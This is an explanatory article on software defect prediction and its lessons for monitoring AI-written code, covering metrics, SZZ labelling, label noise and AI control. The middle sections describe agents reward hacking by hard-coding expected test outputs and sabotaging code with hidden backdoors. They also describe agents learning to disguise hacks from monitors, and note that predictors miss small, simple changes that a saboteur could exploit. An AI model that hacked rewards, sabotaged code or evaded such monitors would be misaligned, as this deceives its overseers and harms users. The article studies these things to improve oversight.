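# Lessons from software defect prediction for monitoring AI-written code

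## Defect predictors and monitors of AI-written code

Software defect prediction uses data to estimate which parts of a program are likely to contain defects. A defect, which most programmers would call a bug, is a fault in the code that makes the program behave wrongly, or could. D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes argue in *Evaluating Defect Prediction Approaches* that because time and staff are limited, it makes sense to send people to the parts of a system that probably hold the most bugs. Researchers have been building defect predictors since the early 1970s.

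More recently, companies that let language models write their software have run into much the same problem. The models produce code faster than engineers can read it, so someone has to decide which code to review carefully. A monitor is a system that scores an AI system's work or actions so that people or other software can block or review the suspicious cases. Monitors of AI-written code are new, but much of defect prediction's record of about fifty years, including its disappointments, is relevant to what we can expect from them.

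### One change, from measurement to review

Suppose a developer rewrites the way an online shop calculates discounts, editing 240 lines across nine files. Colleagues have fixed bugs in one of those files five times in the past year, and she has never worked on this part of the code before. The company uses just-in-time defect prediction, which runs a predictor on each change when the developer submits it.

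Measurement comes first. A program turns the change into a short list of numbers: lines added, files touched, past repairs to those files, the developer's earlier changes in the same area. A statistical model then turns the list into a score. In logistic regression, a common choice, the score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

where each $x$ is one of the measurements. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to old changes whose outcome is already known. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Say it is 0.31 for the discount change. If the company has set its threshold at 0.25, the change stops there and waits for a reviewer, who either finds a fault or spends an hour finding nothing. With a threshold of 0.40 the change would have gone straight out.

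Warnings should come soon after the code is written because developers forget the reasons for their design decisions. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei et al., 2013) gives the example of a developer who is warned at check-in and can quickly revisit the design because the reasons for it are still fresh.

Meta has used several thresholds at once. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes models that score each change for the risk of a severe fault reaching users, with gates that hold back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes. A plain logistic regression caught 18.7%, 27.9% and 84.6% of the severe faults at those three gates. Holding back a random 5% of changes would catch about 5% of the faults, so the model caught nearly four times as many as random selection would at the narrowest gate. At the widest gate it caught only 1.7 times as many,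 because holding back a random half of changes would already catch about half the faults.

*A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (Herbold, 2017) represents each item of software $s$ as a list of measurements $M(s)$. The true label $c(s)$ is 1 if the item contains at least one defect and 0 otherwise. The predictor is a function $h$ that estimates $c(s)$ from $M(s)$. Because $h$ receives only $M(s)$ and not $s$ itself, it cannot detect a defect that does not affect the measurements.

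*KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. A developer moves a file to another folder without editing it. Every measurement of the change is tiny, and a reader who saw only the change would approve it too. But another file, which the change does not touch, still refers to the old location, so the program no longer builds.

### From module complexity to language models

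The earliest predictors used a single input. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, trace the idea to Akiyama, who in 1971 fitted a crude regression of a module's defect density (defects per thousand lines) on its length. A module is a separately written unit of a program, such as a file. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a line of assembly language does far less than a line of a high-level language, and by the mid-1970s researchers wanted better measures. McCabe's cyclomatic number (1976) counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Halstead's measures (1977) start from counts of its operators and operands. McCabe's number was especially popular in industry. Hewlett-Packard, for example, required a redesign of any module that scored above 16.

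This worked less well as prediction than its popularity suggests. Fenton and Neil concluded that size and complexity alone could not predict defects accurately, and that the complexity measures mostly rose and fell with code length. They also report that, in two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that ran almost without failures afterward. One explanation is that testers had tested those modules the most, and the data did not include testing effort.

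*Retrospective* (2025) looks back on a 2007 paper that started with about three dozen code measures and seven data sets, and discarded every measure that did not improve the defect predictor. Two or three measures remained for each data set, and no single measure was kept for most of them.

*Predicting fault incidence using software change history* (2000) examined a very large, long-lived system and found that process metrics were generally more useful for predicting faults than measurements of the code itself. Process metrics describe how people have changed the code, such as how often they changed it or how many authors worked on it. The reasoning is that changes cause bugs, so code that people keep changing is more likely to contain them.

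In the same year, Mockus and Weiss estimated the risk of individual modifications to the software of a telephone switch, shifting the focus from finding defective modules to finding risky changes. *ReDef* (2025) explains that a prediction about a whole file obscures the location of the defect and ignores what a particular change does. The 2013 study by Kamei and colleagues supplied what became the standard measurements of a change, covering its size, its spread across files, the history of those files and the experience of its author.

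In 2019, researchers began training neural networks on the text of each change and the developer's note describing it, starting with a system named DeepJIT. From 2022 they added language models already trained on large amounts of code. These newer methods have not consistently outperformed simpler ones. Hesamolhokama and colleagues cite a 2021 result in which a simple model with one feature, the amount of code changed, matched much more complex systems. But at Meta, language models tuned for risk caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many severe faults as the regression at the three gates. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) found the opposite at the streaming service Prime Video, where a model built on interpretable features of each change picked up risks that language models classifying the change directly had missed.

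### Why AI-written code needs monitors

Human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity, but the count is roughly the right measure of a reviewer's work, since somebody has to read those lines.

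Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern with smaller effects in a broader study of 718 firms, which compared those that adopted coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents, which carry out long tasks semi-autonomously, raised lines of code by 30% and submissions for review by 23%. The study detected no increase in finished software, and its estimates rule out a gain above 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review, which took longer and sent more work back for revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the study, says review time rose by 49%.

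Many firms have responded by handing review to AI as well. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders reported by Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

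An output-based monitor reads what a model produces: its code, the tool calls it uses to run programs or edit files, and any reasoning it writes down. If the monitor does not see the written reasoning, it is called an action-only monitor. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a copy of Claude that reads each proposed code change before it is merged, is an output-based monitor.

An internal-signal monitor uses numbers computed inside the model while it works. These may be token probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token, or fragment of text, is. They may also be hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent each token at one of the model's layers. People can't interpret hidden states directly, so a monitor that uses them usually includes a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them.

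### Mistakes, reward hacks and sabotage

"Bad code" can mean at least three things that a monitor might be looking for, and the code can look very different in each case. The discount calculation can serve as an example again, this time with a coding agent as its author.

The agent might misread the pricing rules and apply a discount twice. Defect predictors have always been designed to find honest mistakes like this one.

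Or the agent might notice that the tests try only three sample baskets, and write code that just returns the three expected totals. This is reward hacking, which means passing a check by a shortcut instead of doing the task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for passing such checks during training. No test fails, but comparing the code with the tests reveals the hack.

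The third case is sabotage, in which the agent deliberately builds harm or malfunction into work that appears sound. For example, the agent might write a discount calculation that is correct for every ordinary customer but lets an outsider set prices. A careless programmer could write exactly the same lines by accident. Whether the flaw was deliberate hardly matters when deciding whether to block the change, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to keep using the model.

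Much of the research on monitors for this last case is called AI control. AI control measures are meant to keep an AI system's work safe even if the system is acting against its overseers. People can apply them without first establishing whether the system can be trusted.

### Measuring a detector

The same terms describe the successes and failures of both predictors and monitors. Herbold's survey gives the standard formulas, all built from four counts. The examples below use a hypothetical set of 1,000 code changes, of which 50 are defective. A detector flags 80 changes, and 40 of those are defective.

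| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | a bad item that the detector flags | 40 defective changes go to a reviewer |
| False positive (FP) | a good item that the detector flags | 40 sound changes go to a reviewer too |
| False negative (FN) | a bad item that the detector passes | 10 defective changes go out unread |
| True negative (TN) | a good item that the detector passes | 910 sound changes go out unread |
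| Recall | share of bad items flagged, TP / (TP + FN) | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are bad, TP / (TP + FP) | 40 of 80, or 50% |
| False-positive rate | share of good items flagged, FP / (FP + TN) | 40 of 950, or about 4% |
| Base rate | share of all items that are bad, before any detection | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| AUC (or AUROC) | probability that a random bad item scores above a random good one | at 0.81, the defective change of a random pair scores higher 81 times in 100 |

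A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUC of 0.5. Unlike recall and precision, AUC does not depend on the chosen threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but sometimes misleading about how well they will work in use.

The 5% base rate in the example is realistic. At Prime Video, about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents, yet the company freezes all changes during live events. On past data kept out of training, the Prime Video model reached a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788. If 5% of those test changes were bad, the model would raise only about three false alarms per 950 safe changes. The team had not yet tried the model alongside live events.

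Anthropic calculated that its automated reviewer, run on every change, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a substantial share, since strong engineers had let these bugs through. But recall alone is little evidence of how useful a reviewer is, because the amount people would have had to read depends on its false positives.

*Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) reports both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of a monitor named Gleipnir. The test set held 124 reward hacks and 1,823 legitimate runs by coding agents on nine problems, so the base rate of hacks was 6%. At a strict threshold, Gleipnir flagged 28% of the hacks and 1.1% of the legitimate runs, or about 35 hacks and 20 false alarms. Its precision on this sample was therefore a little under two thirds.

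Most of the misses came from one problem, which accounted for 69 of the 124 hacks. Gleipnir's AUC on that problem was 0.858, so it tended to rank the hacks above the honest runs, but at most 3% of them scored high enough to be flagged. On the other eight problems its recall must have been around 60%. How well the monitor works therefore depends heavily on which hacks an agent produces.

### How far the analogy goes

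A defect predictor and a monitor of AI-written code both rank work by risk so that a few reviewers can focus on the items most likely to be bad. Both require someone to choose the detector's inputs, find examples of good and bad work to build and test it on, and pick a threshold. Bad items are usually a small minority. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day, a small fraction of which can cause severe incidents. A company running thousands of coding agents would be in a similar situation. For honest mistakes by a model, the two tasks are nearly the same.

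The analogy weakens because defect prediction assumes an author who is not hiding anything. D'Ambros and colleagues give the reasoning behind each family of predictors: complex components are harder to change, complex changes go wrong more often than simple ones, and past defects predict future defects. These reasons all concern honest mistakes, whereas a saboteur can choose a small, simple change to a file with few past defects. Reward hacking falls in between. An agent may hack its reward without intending to conceal anything, but *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* warns that if developers use a monitor's score as a training signal, strong pressure against the monitor can teach the agent to disguise its hacks. Human programmers have rarely had a comparable incentive to get past a defect predictor.

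Monitors also have an advantage over defect predictors, whose only information about a human author comes from the code and the record of earlier changes. When the author is a language model, its developer can log every action, keep any reasoning the model writes down, and record the hidden states that produced each line.

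## What predictors read: code measurements, change history and text

Most defect predictors use measurements of the code, records of how people changed it, or its text. There are sensible reasons to expect each to correlate with defects, but many of those reasons are about human programmers.

### Size and complexity

Code metrics measure the code itself, and the usual argument for them is that people make more mistakes in code that is hard to understand. Modern sets include much more than length and McCabe's number. Rahman and Devanbu (2013), in *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better*, used 54, including the depth of nested statements and the ratio of comments to code.

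A defect can leave all of these numbers unchanged. In one of Rahman and Devanbu's examples, a programmer replaces a text-copying function that has a length limit with a similar one that has none. This can create a serious security hole, yet the file is as long and as complex as before. The version history, however, now shows a recent edit and who made it.

### Fourteen measurements of a change

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* measured changes rather than files. Its 14 measurements fall into five groups.

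| Group | Measurements | Why they might predict defects |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | subsystems, directories and files touched; entropy | the developer has to keep track of every place that a scattered change affects |
| Size | lines added; lines deleted; length of the files before the change | more new code means more chances for a mistake |
| Purpose | whether the change fixes a defect | files that had defects before tend to have more later |
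| History | developers who changed the files before; average time since the last change to each file; number of distinct changes that last modified the files | files with many past authors and many past changes tend to contain more defects |
| Experience | the developer's earlier changes; the same count weighted toward recent years; earlier changes to the same subsystems | in some earlier research, experienced programmers introduced fewer defects |

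Entropy measures how evenly a change is spread over its files. If $p_k$ is the share of the modified lines that are in file $k$, and the change touches $n$ files, then

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A change that modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files, $\log_2 3$, gives 0.92. If 58 of the 60 lines were in one file and one was in each of the other two, the normalized entropy would be 0.15.

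Kamei and colleagues applied these measurements to more than 250,000 changes in six open-source projects, including Mozilla and PostgreSQL, and five commercial ones from two companies. For each project they fitted a logistic regression to nine tenths of the changes and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth. On average, the models classified 68% of changes correctly, with a recall of 64% and a precision of 34%. Recall and precision were slightly higher for open-source projects (67% and 37%) than for commercial ones (62% and 32%).

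The models were right 68% of the time, but a model that never flagged anything would have been right about 80% of the time, because about 20% of the open-source changes introduced a defect. The daily workload gives a better idea of the models' value than accuracy does. An average open-source project received 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The model flagged 3.4 changes a day, of which 1.3 introduced a defect.

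Kamei and colleagues also considered a team with time to read only 20% of the modified lines. A version of the model that ranked changes by expected defects per line found 35% of the defect-inducing changes within that limit (28% in open-source projects and 43% in commercial ones). A team reading changes in random order would find 20%.

Some measurements were linked to higher risk in some projects and lower risk in others. More developer experience lowered the estimated risk in three projects and raised it in three others, perhaps because experienced developers get the harder parts of a system. Changes to recently edited files were riskier in the open-source projects but safer in two of the commercial ones. The models were also especially likely to miss bad changes that touched few files, a weakness that a saboteur could exploit.

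### Change history against code metrics

Rahman and Devanbu compared 54 code metrics with 14 process metrics across 85 releases of 12 open-source Java projects. They trained each model on one release and tested it on the next, as a real team would have to. Process metrics did significantly better with all four learning methods, and adding code metrics did not improve the results. Code metrics alone still reached an AUC of around 0.8, but they were hardly better than chance when the comparison assumed that inspectors could read only 20% of the code.

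Rahman and Devanbu attribute this to how little code metrics change. A file's code metrics had a correlation of about 0.96 from one release to the next, while most process metrics varied a great deal. Models built on code metrics therefore kept flagging the same files. These tended to be large files with relatively few defects per line, so finding each bug means reading more code.

*Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (Majumder, Mody and Menzies, 2020) repeated the comparison on 700 projects and 722,471 commits (recorded changes). The best models using process metrics had a median recall of 98% and an AUC of 0.95, compared with 44% and 0.54 for code metrics. Models using code metrics found almost no defects that those using process metrics had missed.

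The true gap is probably smaller, because the data set included buggy files both with the bug and after the fix. A fix often changes only a few lines, so the two versions have nearly the same length and complexity. Code metrics can barely distinguish them, but their change histories necessarily differ. Process metrics also had no significant advantage in how many bugs a reader would find in the first 20% of the code, which conflicts with the 2013 result.

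Still, it is fairly well established that process metrics generally predict defects better than code metrics do. *An Empirical Study on Software Defect Prediction with a Simplified Metric Set* (2014) cites a review of 106 papers in which process metrics appeared to predict defects found after release better than any static code metrics did. *Predicting post-release defects with knowledge units (KUs) of programming languages* (2024) mentions one exception, scripts that set up servers and networks, where code metrics did better.

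The evidence is much less clear on which process metrics matter. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (Shrikanth and Menzies, 2020) tested ten common beliefs on more than 300,000 changes in 37 projects. Only two had strong support: commits with more added and removed lines are more bug-prone, and so are files whose main contributors wrote less of them. Just 30% of surveyed developers believed the second. The most popular belief, which 76% held, was that files with a complex change history tend to be buggy, but the evidence for it was weaker. The evidence for the beliefs also tended to weaken as projects matured.

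### Text, and two studies from 2026

The text of a program contains details that the measurements leave out, so a reader who knows the two text-copying functions can see the danger at once. *From Illusion to Insight* (2025) makes the case for language models on the grounds that they can analyze how parts of the code depend on one another and judge code without labeled examples. In two studies from 2026, predictors that use measurements did better than language models, but neither result is as decisive as it first appears.

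In *Will It Break in Production?*, De Rosa and Liguori (2026) trained models to distinguish residual faults from other faults in Python projects. Residual faults get through testing and come to light only after release. They trained the models on 83 measurements of about 4,000 faults, tested them on 505 faults from a separate collection, and scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are.

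The best metric-based model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.735. Among commercial language models given only the code, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.723, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.527 and GPT-4.1 0.429. Three smaller models, which De Rosa and Liguori trained for the task, scored between 0.32 and 0.46.

But 284 of the 505 test faults were residual, so calling every fault residual would give an F1 of 0.72. Gemini labeled almost every fault residual. The random forest was only slightly more selective, and wrongly labeled 155 of the 221 other faults as residual. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the language models, because they were given only the code, which doesn't show its age. Age was one of the most useful measurements, with older code more likely to hold residual faults.

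De Rosa and Liguori also extracted hidden states from a language model as it processed the code. The hidden states correlated only weakly with the metrics, which suggests the two contain different information, but predictors that combined them did worse than predictors that used the metrics alone.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, the Prime Video study, used 28 features that come only from the change and the files it modifies. Unlike the process-metric literature, it used no data about past defects or the developer, because the company had privacy concerns about developer data and many of its projects were too new to have much history. A language model measured the features, so the team didn't have to write a separate tool for each programming language. A model built from decision trees then made the predictions.

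That combination reached an F1 of 0.846 on 2,980 changes, of which 149 had caused incidents. The best result from asking a language model for a verdict directly was 0.261, even though its prompt included the change, the extracted features and a few labeled examples. It found 78% of the risky changes, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were risky. (Newer language models have since overtaken the ones in both studies.)

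The Prime Video team also tested groups of features separately. Measurements of code structure and complexity reached 0.809 alone, while measurements of how much had changed reached only 0.565. This is hard to reconcile with Shrikanth and Menzies, who found change size to be one of the two reliable signals. One possible explanation is that a file's code metrics change so little that they can identify the file. The Prime Video test mixed earlier and later changes, so the model may partly have recognized files that had caused incidents in its training data. Training on earlier changes and testing on later ones would help settle this, and the team lists it as future work.

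### When the author is a model

The Prime Video team argues that its features still apply to AI-written code because they describe the change and not its author, but it did not test this. The question matters for a growing share of software. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of GitHub repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

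Developer experience is the predictor that most clearly loses value when agents write the code. When it predicts defects, it does so because people learn a system by working on it. An agent's count of earlier changes can grow quickly, but the underlying model does not learn from those changes unless it is retrained. On its thousandth change to the online shop, the agent knows only what it reads in the code or in any notes it has kept. If the company switches to a new model under the same account, the new model's count will also include the old model's changes.

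Authorship measures have a similar problem. Madeyski and Jureczko (2015) recommended adding the number of distinct committers to code metrics, but if a single agent account makes nearly every change, that number is one for most files. Every file then has a dominant owner, so the ownership signal that Shrikanth and Menzies found also disappears.

Older projects still have a change history that predictors can use. A file that people have repaired five times is probably still difficult, whether a person or an agent edits it next. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) relies on the same idea in giving agents a project's commit history to help them locate reported bugs. But if an agent delivers a whole program in one large commit, there is no history to measure.

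Even where change history exists, what counts as normal is shifting. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) cites data showing that code churn, the amount of code people add, rewrite and delete, has risen since 2021 as AI adoption has grown. A predictor fitted to the old levels could flag far more changes even if the code is no worse.

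The size of a change probably still matters when agents write the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes a study of 33,000 pull requests by agents, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Those that maintainers did not merge were larger and failed automated checks more often.

The evidence on complexity and style is mixed. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes AI-written code as more concise, uniform and repetitive than human code. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work that found ChatGPT's code more complex than human code. Both findings may be right for the models examined, in which case a fixed complexity threshold would be too strict for one model and too lenient for another. Uniformity also makes style less useful for predicting defects. Sloppy formatting may indicate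 a rushed programmer, but a model can produce tidy code whether or not the logic is correct.

The meaning of the code is difficult for people to check too. Of the 20 developers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 19 said that AI tools tend to produce syntactically valid code with subtle bugs that are hard to spot by simple inspection. Eight thought that many AI faults resemble human ones, though almost all had also seen bugs specific to AI.

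### What could replace the lost inputs

The model version is an obvious substitute for the developer's identity. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automated code checkers on human and AI-written samples and found that the kinds and numbers of problems differed between humans and AI, and from one model to another. But *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which tried to predict which of 1,130 security-related pull requests written by agents would be rejected, found that the agent's identity helped little. The size of the change and the lengths of its title and description were much more useful.

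Task type is another possible input. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) included it and the type of agent among 64 features for predicting whether maintainers would merge a pull request.

What an agent reads before it writes code also appears to affect defects. In an experiment reported in *Comment Traps* (2025), AI assistants wrote code with more defects when they were shown defective code that had been commented out. The controls were prompts with no such code and prompts with harmless commented-out code of the same length. A predictor with access to the agent's prompt and context might therefore catch risks that are invisible in the finished change, though the study did not include one.

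The agent's log could be the best replacement for experience. It can show whether the agent read the surrounding code before editing it, how many attempts it needed, and whether it ran the tests. Output-based monitors already check such logs for signs of reward hacking and sabotage, so it would be a small step to use the logs to predict unintentional mistakes too.

Much of the research on agents' pull requests predicts outcomes such as review effort and acceptance rather than defects. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analyzed 33,707 of these pull requests and used simple features, such as file types and change size, to predict which would take the most review effort, with an AUC of 0.96. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) was much less successful at predicting the number of comments and the time to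 merge, so the high AUC may depend on how one defines effort. A change can also be quick to review and still be wrong. GitHub records merges and comments automatically, which makes them convenient to study, but it does not record which changes introduced a defect, so researchers have to reconstruct that afterward.

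## How code comes to be labelled defective

Researchers usually trace a defect to its origin by working backward from its repair. They find a commit that fixed a bug, see which lines it changed, and look up which earlier commit last changed those lines. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published this method in 2005, and it became known as the SZZ algorithm after their initials. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the 15 public data sets for defect prediction and found that 8 relied on at least part of the algorithm. One of the 8 holds the open-source projects from the 2013 study by Kamei and colleagues.

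### From a bug report to a change

SZZ needs a project's bug reports and its commit history.

1. Find the commits that fixed bugs. The algorithm searches commit messages for numbers that match a bug report. It then checks whether the match is plausible, for example whether someone marked the report as fixed and whether the commit's author was the person assigned to it.
2. List the lines that each fix deleted or modified.
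3. Look up the commit that last touched each of those lines before the fix. Git, the most common version control system, has a command for this called blame.
4. Discard commits made after someone reported the bug, since the bug already existed by then. (SZZ keeps a few of these, such as earlier attempts at a fix that didn't work.)

The commits that remain get the label "defective", and all other commits count as clean. Data sets that label whole files often skip the last two steps. Instead, a file counts as defective in a release if it needed a fix for a bug reported within six months of that release. Herbold and colleagues found no empirical basis for the six-month limit.

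### A wrong label in five lines

Suppose the online shop promises an extra 5% off any basket of 100 or more. In January a developer writes the five lines below, but types `> 100`, so a basket of exactly 100 gets no extra discount. In March a colleague renames the variable `total` to `basket`, which changes three lines but not what the program does. A customer complains in June, and someone fixes the bug by changing `>` to `>=` in line 3.

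| Line | Code just before the fix | Written in | Last touched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def price(basket, code):` | January | March |
| 2 | `rate = RATES.get(code, 0)` | January | January |
| 3 | `if basket > 100:` | January | March |
| 4 | `rate = rate + 0.05` | January | January |
| 5 | `return basket * (1 - rate)` | January | March |

SZZ looks up line 3, finds the March commit and stops there. It therefore labels the harmless renaming as defective and the January commit, which contains the mistake, as clean.

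Later variants of SZZ ignore changes to comments and blank lines, and some also ignore renaming and other reorganization of code. But *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variant that detects such reorganization works only for Java, so it can't be used on the example, which is in Python. AI-written code could make the problem worse. If an agent rewrites a whole file to make a small improvement, every line will appear to date from the rewrite.

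Some bugs cannot be traced by any method based on blame. If the January developer had forgotten to reject expired discount codes, the fix would add a check and delete nothing, leaving no old line to look up. In the Linux kernel, 17.47% of bug fixes only add code, and in another 7.20% the commit that caused the bug changed a different file from the one fixed. Lyu and colleagues conclude that nearly a quarter of the kernel's bugs are untraceable with SZZ.

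A bug can also come from more than one commit. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) contains 279 small artificial commit histories in which the commits responsible for the bug are known. In one of them, two commits each added part of a faulty condition, and ordinary blame finds only the later one.

### Bug reports that are not about bugs

This labelling assumes that reports filed as bugs describe actual bugs. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, tested that assumption by reading 7,401 resolved issue reports from five open-source Java projects. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% described something else, such as a request for a new feature or a gap in the documentation. One was about a setting that had no effect, and the solution was to correct the setting's spelling in the manual.

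Users file many of the reports, and they tend to regard any unwelcome behavior as a bug. Many tracking systems also set the category to "bug" by default. A developer who has solved the problem could correct the category but has little reason to.

When Herzig and colleagues traced the reports to files, they found that on average 39% of the files marked defective had never had a bug, with a range of 21% to 70% across projects. Between 16% and 40% of the files ranked in the top tenth by number of bugs did not belong there. A predictor trained on such data partly learns which files people change, for whatever reason. This may also make process metrics look like better predictors than they are, because they measure changes to files.

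The 33.8% figure depends on how a bug is defined. Herzig and colleagues counted a report about excessive memory use as a request for improvement, but someone whose server had run out of memory might well call it a bug. On the other hand, the second reader rechecked only the reports that the first had marked as misfiled, so the pair probably missed some misfiled reports.

Herbold and colleagues found an even higher rate in 38 Apache projects, where about 43% of bug reports were misfiled. SZZ can also match a commit to the wrong report. In one project, a core developer had filed a test report numbered 1, so SZZ could treat any commit by that developer as a bug fix if its message contained a 1. Because of both problems, only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as fixes fixed a bug, and it missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

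Even a commit that fixes a real bug often includes unrelated changes. Herbold and colleagues cite a manual check in which about 64% of the file changes in bug-fixing commits were not part of the fix. Many were edits to tests or comments.

### Which fixes get linked

Developers often don't mention a bug report when they fix the bug. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, confirmed 1,930 bug fixes on GitHub by hand, and only 11% of them referred to a valid report.

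Bird, Bachmann and colleagues found strong evidence in 2009 that links were missing in a systematically biased way. Developers were less likely to link fixes for severe bugs, and experienced developers linked more of their fixes than others did. A predictor trained on linked fixes would therefore learn less about severe bugs than if the links were missing at random.

Nguyen, Adams and Hassan, in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, tested whether careless record-keeping explained the bias by repeating the analysis on IBM's Jazz project, where the tools required developers to say which issue each change addressed. Of 9,462 fixed defects, 85% had a link to the code. The bias toward less severe bugs was gone, but the linked fixes still came from more experienced developers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this remaining bias comes from the way people develop software and that better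 linking would not remove it. Jazz is a single, unusually disciplined project, so these results may not hold elsewhere.

### How accurate SZZ is

For years, researchers judged SZZ mainly by inspecting small samples of its output from projects they had not worked on. Better evidence comes from developers who name the commit that introduced the bug they are fixing. Rosa and colleagues searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for messages that do this. Linux kernel developers have routinely recorded this information since 2013. For *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) collected 76,046 pairs, each made up of a fix and a commit that its developer blamed for the bug. All six versions of SZZ that they tested had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60.

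Language models are considerably better at identifying the commits that introduced bugs. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) uses one to judge the candidate commits that `git blame` produces. In one Linux case, it correctly rejected a commit that had only changed an argument to a logging function. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), Risse and Böhme let an agent search the history of every file that the fix touched.

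| Test data | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,115 GitHub fixes (Rosa and colleagues) | original SZZ | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 1,115 GitHub fixes (Rosa and colleagues) | SZZ, keeping only the latest candidate | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 200 Linux fixes (Risse and Böhme) | original SZZ | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 200 Linux fixes (Risse and Böhme) | *LLM4SZZ* | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 200 Linux fixes (Risse and Böhme) | agent | 0.78 | 0.76 |

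The agent did slightly better still on 100 fixes published after its model's training data ended, so memorisation alone doesn't explain its results. A simpler version, which turns the fix into short search strings and looks for them in old commits, did at least as well and cost 43% less.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic for every method. Developers can name the commit that introduced a bug only if they found it, so the test data probably underrepresent bugs whose origins are hard to trace. Most defect prediction results are also based on the older labels.

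### Defects that nobody has found yet

A change with an undiscovered defect looks the same as a clean one. *Detecting Concept Drift*, a 2023 paper on the reliability of defect predictions, cites earlier work by Cabral and colleagues in which defects took from one day to more than 11 years to discover. The 2023 paper gives typical median discovery times of about 90 days or less.

A team that keeps retraining its predictor must therefore decide how long to wait before calling a change clean. *IRJIT* (2022) describes the usual procedure. A change becomes a defective example as soon as someone traces a bug to it, and a clean example if nobody has by the end of the waiting period. If a bug turns up later, the label changes to defective. Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise. But if the median delay is also 90 days, half of the changes that eventually prove defective are marked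 clean when the wait ends.

The same thing happens with whole releases. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021) gives the example of a defect that enters a file in release 1 and is fixed in release 3. Anyone who assembles the data after release 2 will label the file clean in releases 1 and 2. Later discoveries can only change labels from clean to defective, so these errors all leave defective code labelled clean.

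*On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020) measured the effect of missing labels on 15 kinds of classifier, using more than 4,000 bugs from 19 Apache projects. The missing labels lowered recall and made it hard to tell which classifier was best. Leaving the most recent releases out of the data improved accuracy significantly. This remedy would be harder to use for AI-written code, because a company that switches coding models every few months might have to leave out everything its current model has written.

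### How much label noise a predictor can tolerate

Defect predictors can tolerate some wrong labels. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Dealing with Noise in Defect Prediction*, randomly reversed some of the training labels in data they considered clean. Given enough defective examples, the predictors still performed well when all the errors were in one direction. Performance fell significantly once 20% to 35% of the labels were wrong and the errors went both ways.

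Real labelling errors are not purely random. *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation*, by Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues, used the corrected reports from Herzig and colleagues for two of the five projects. The best predictor of a misfiled report was whether the same person had misfiled reports before. Training on the uncorrected labels rarely hurt precision, but it reduced recall to between 56% and 68% of the recall of models trained on the corrected labels.

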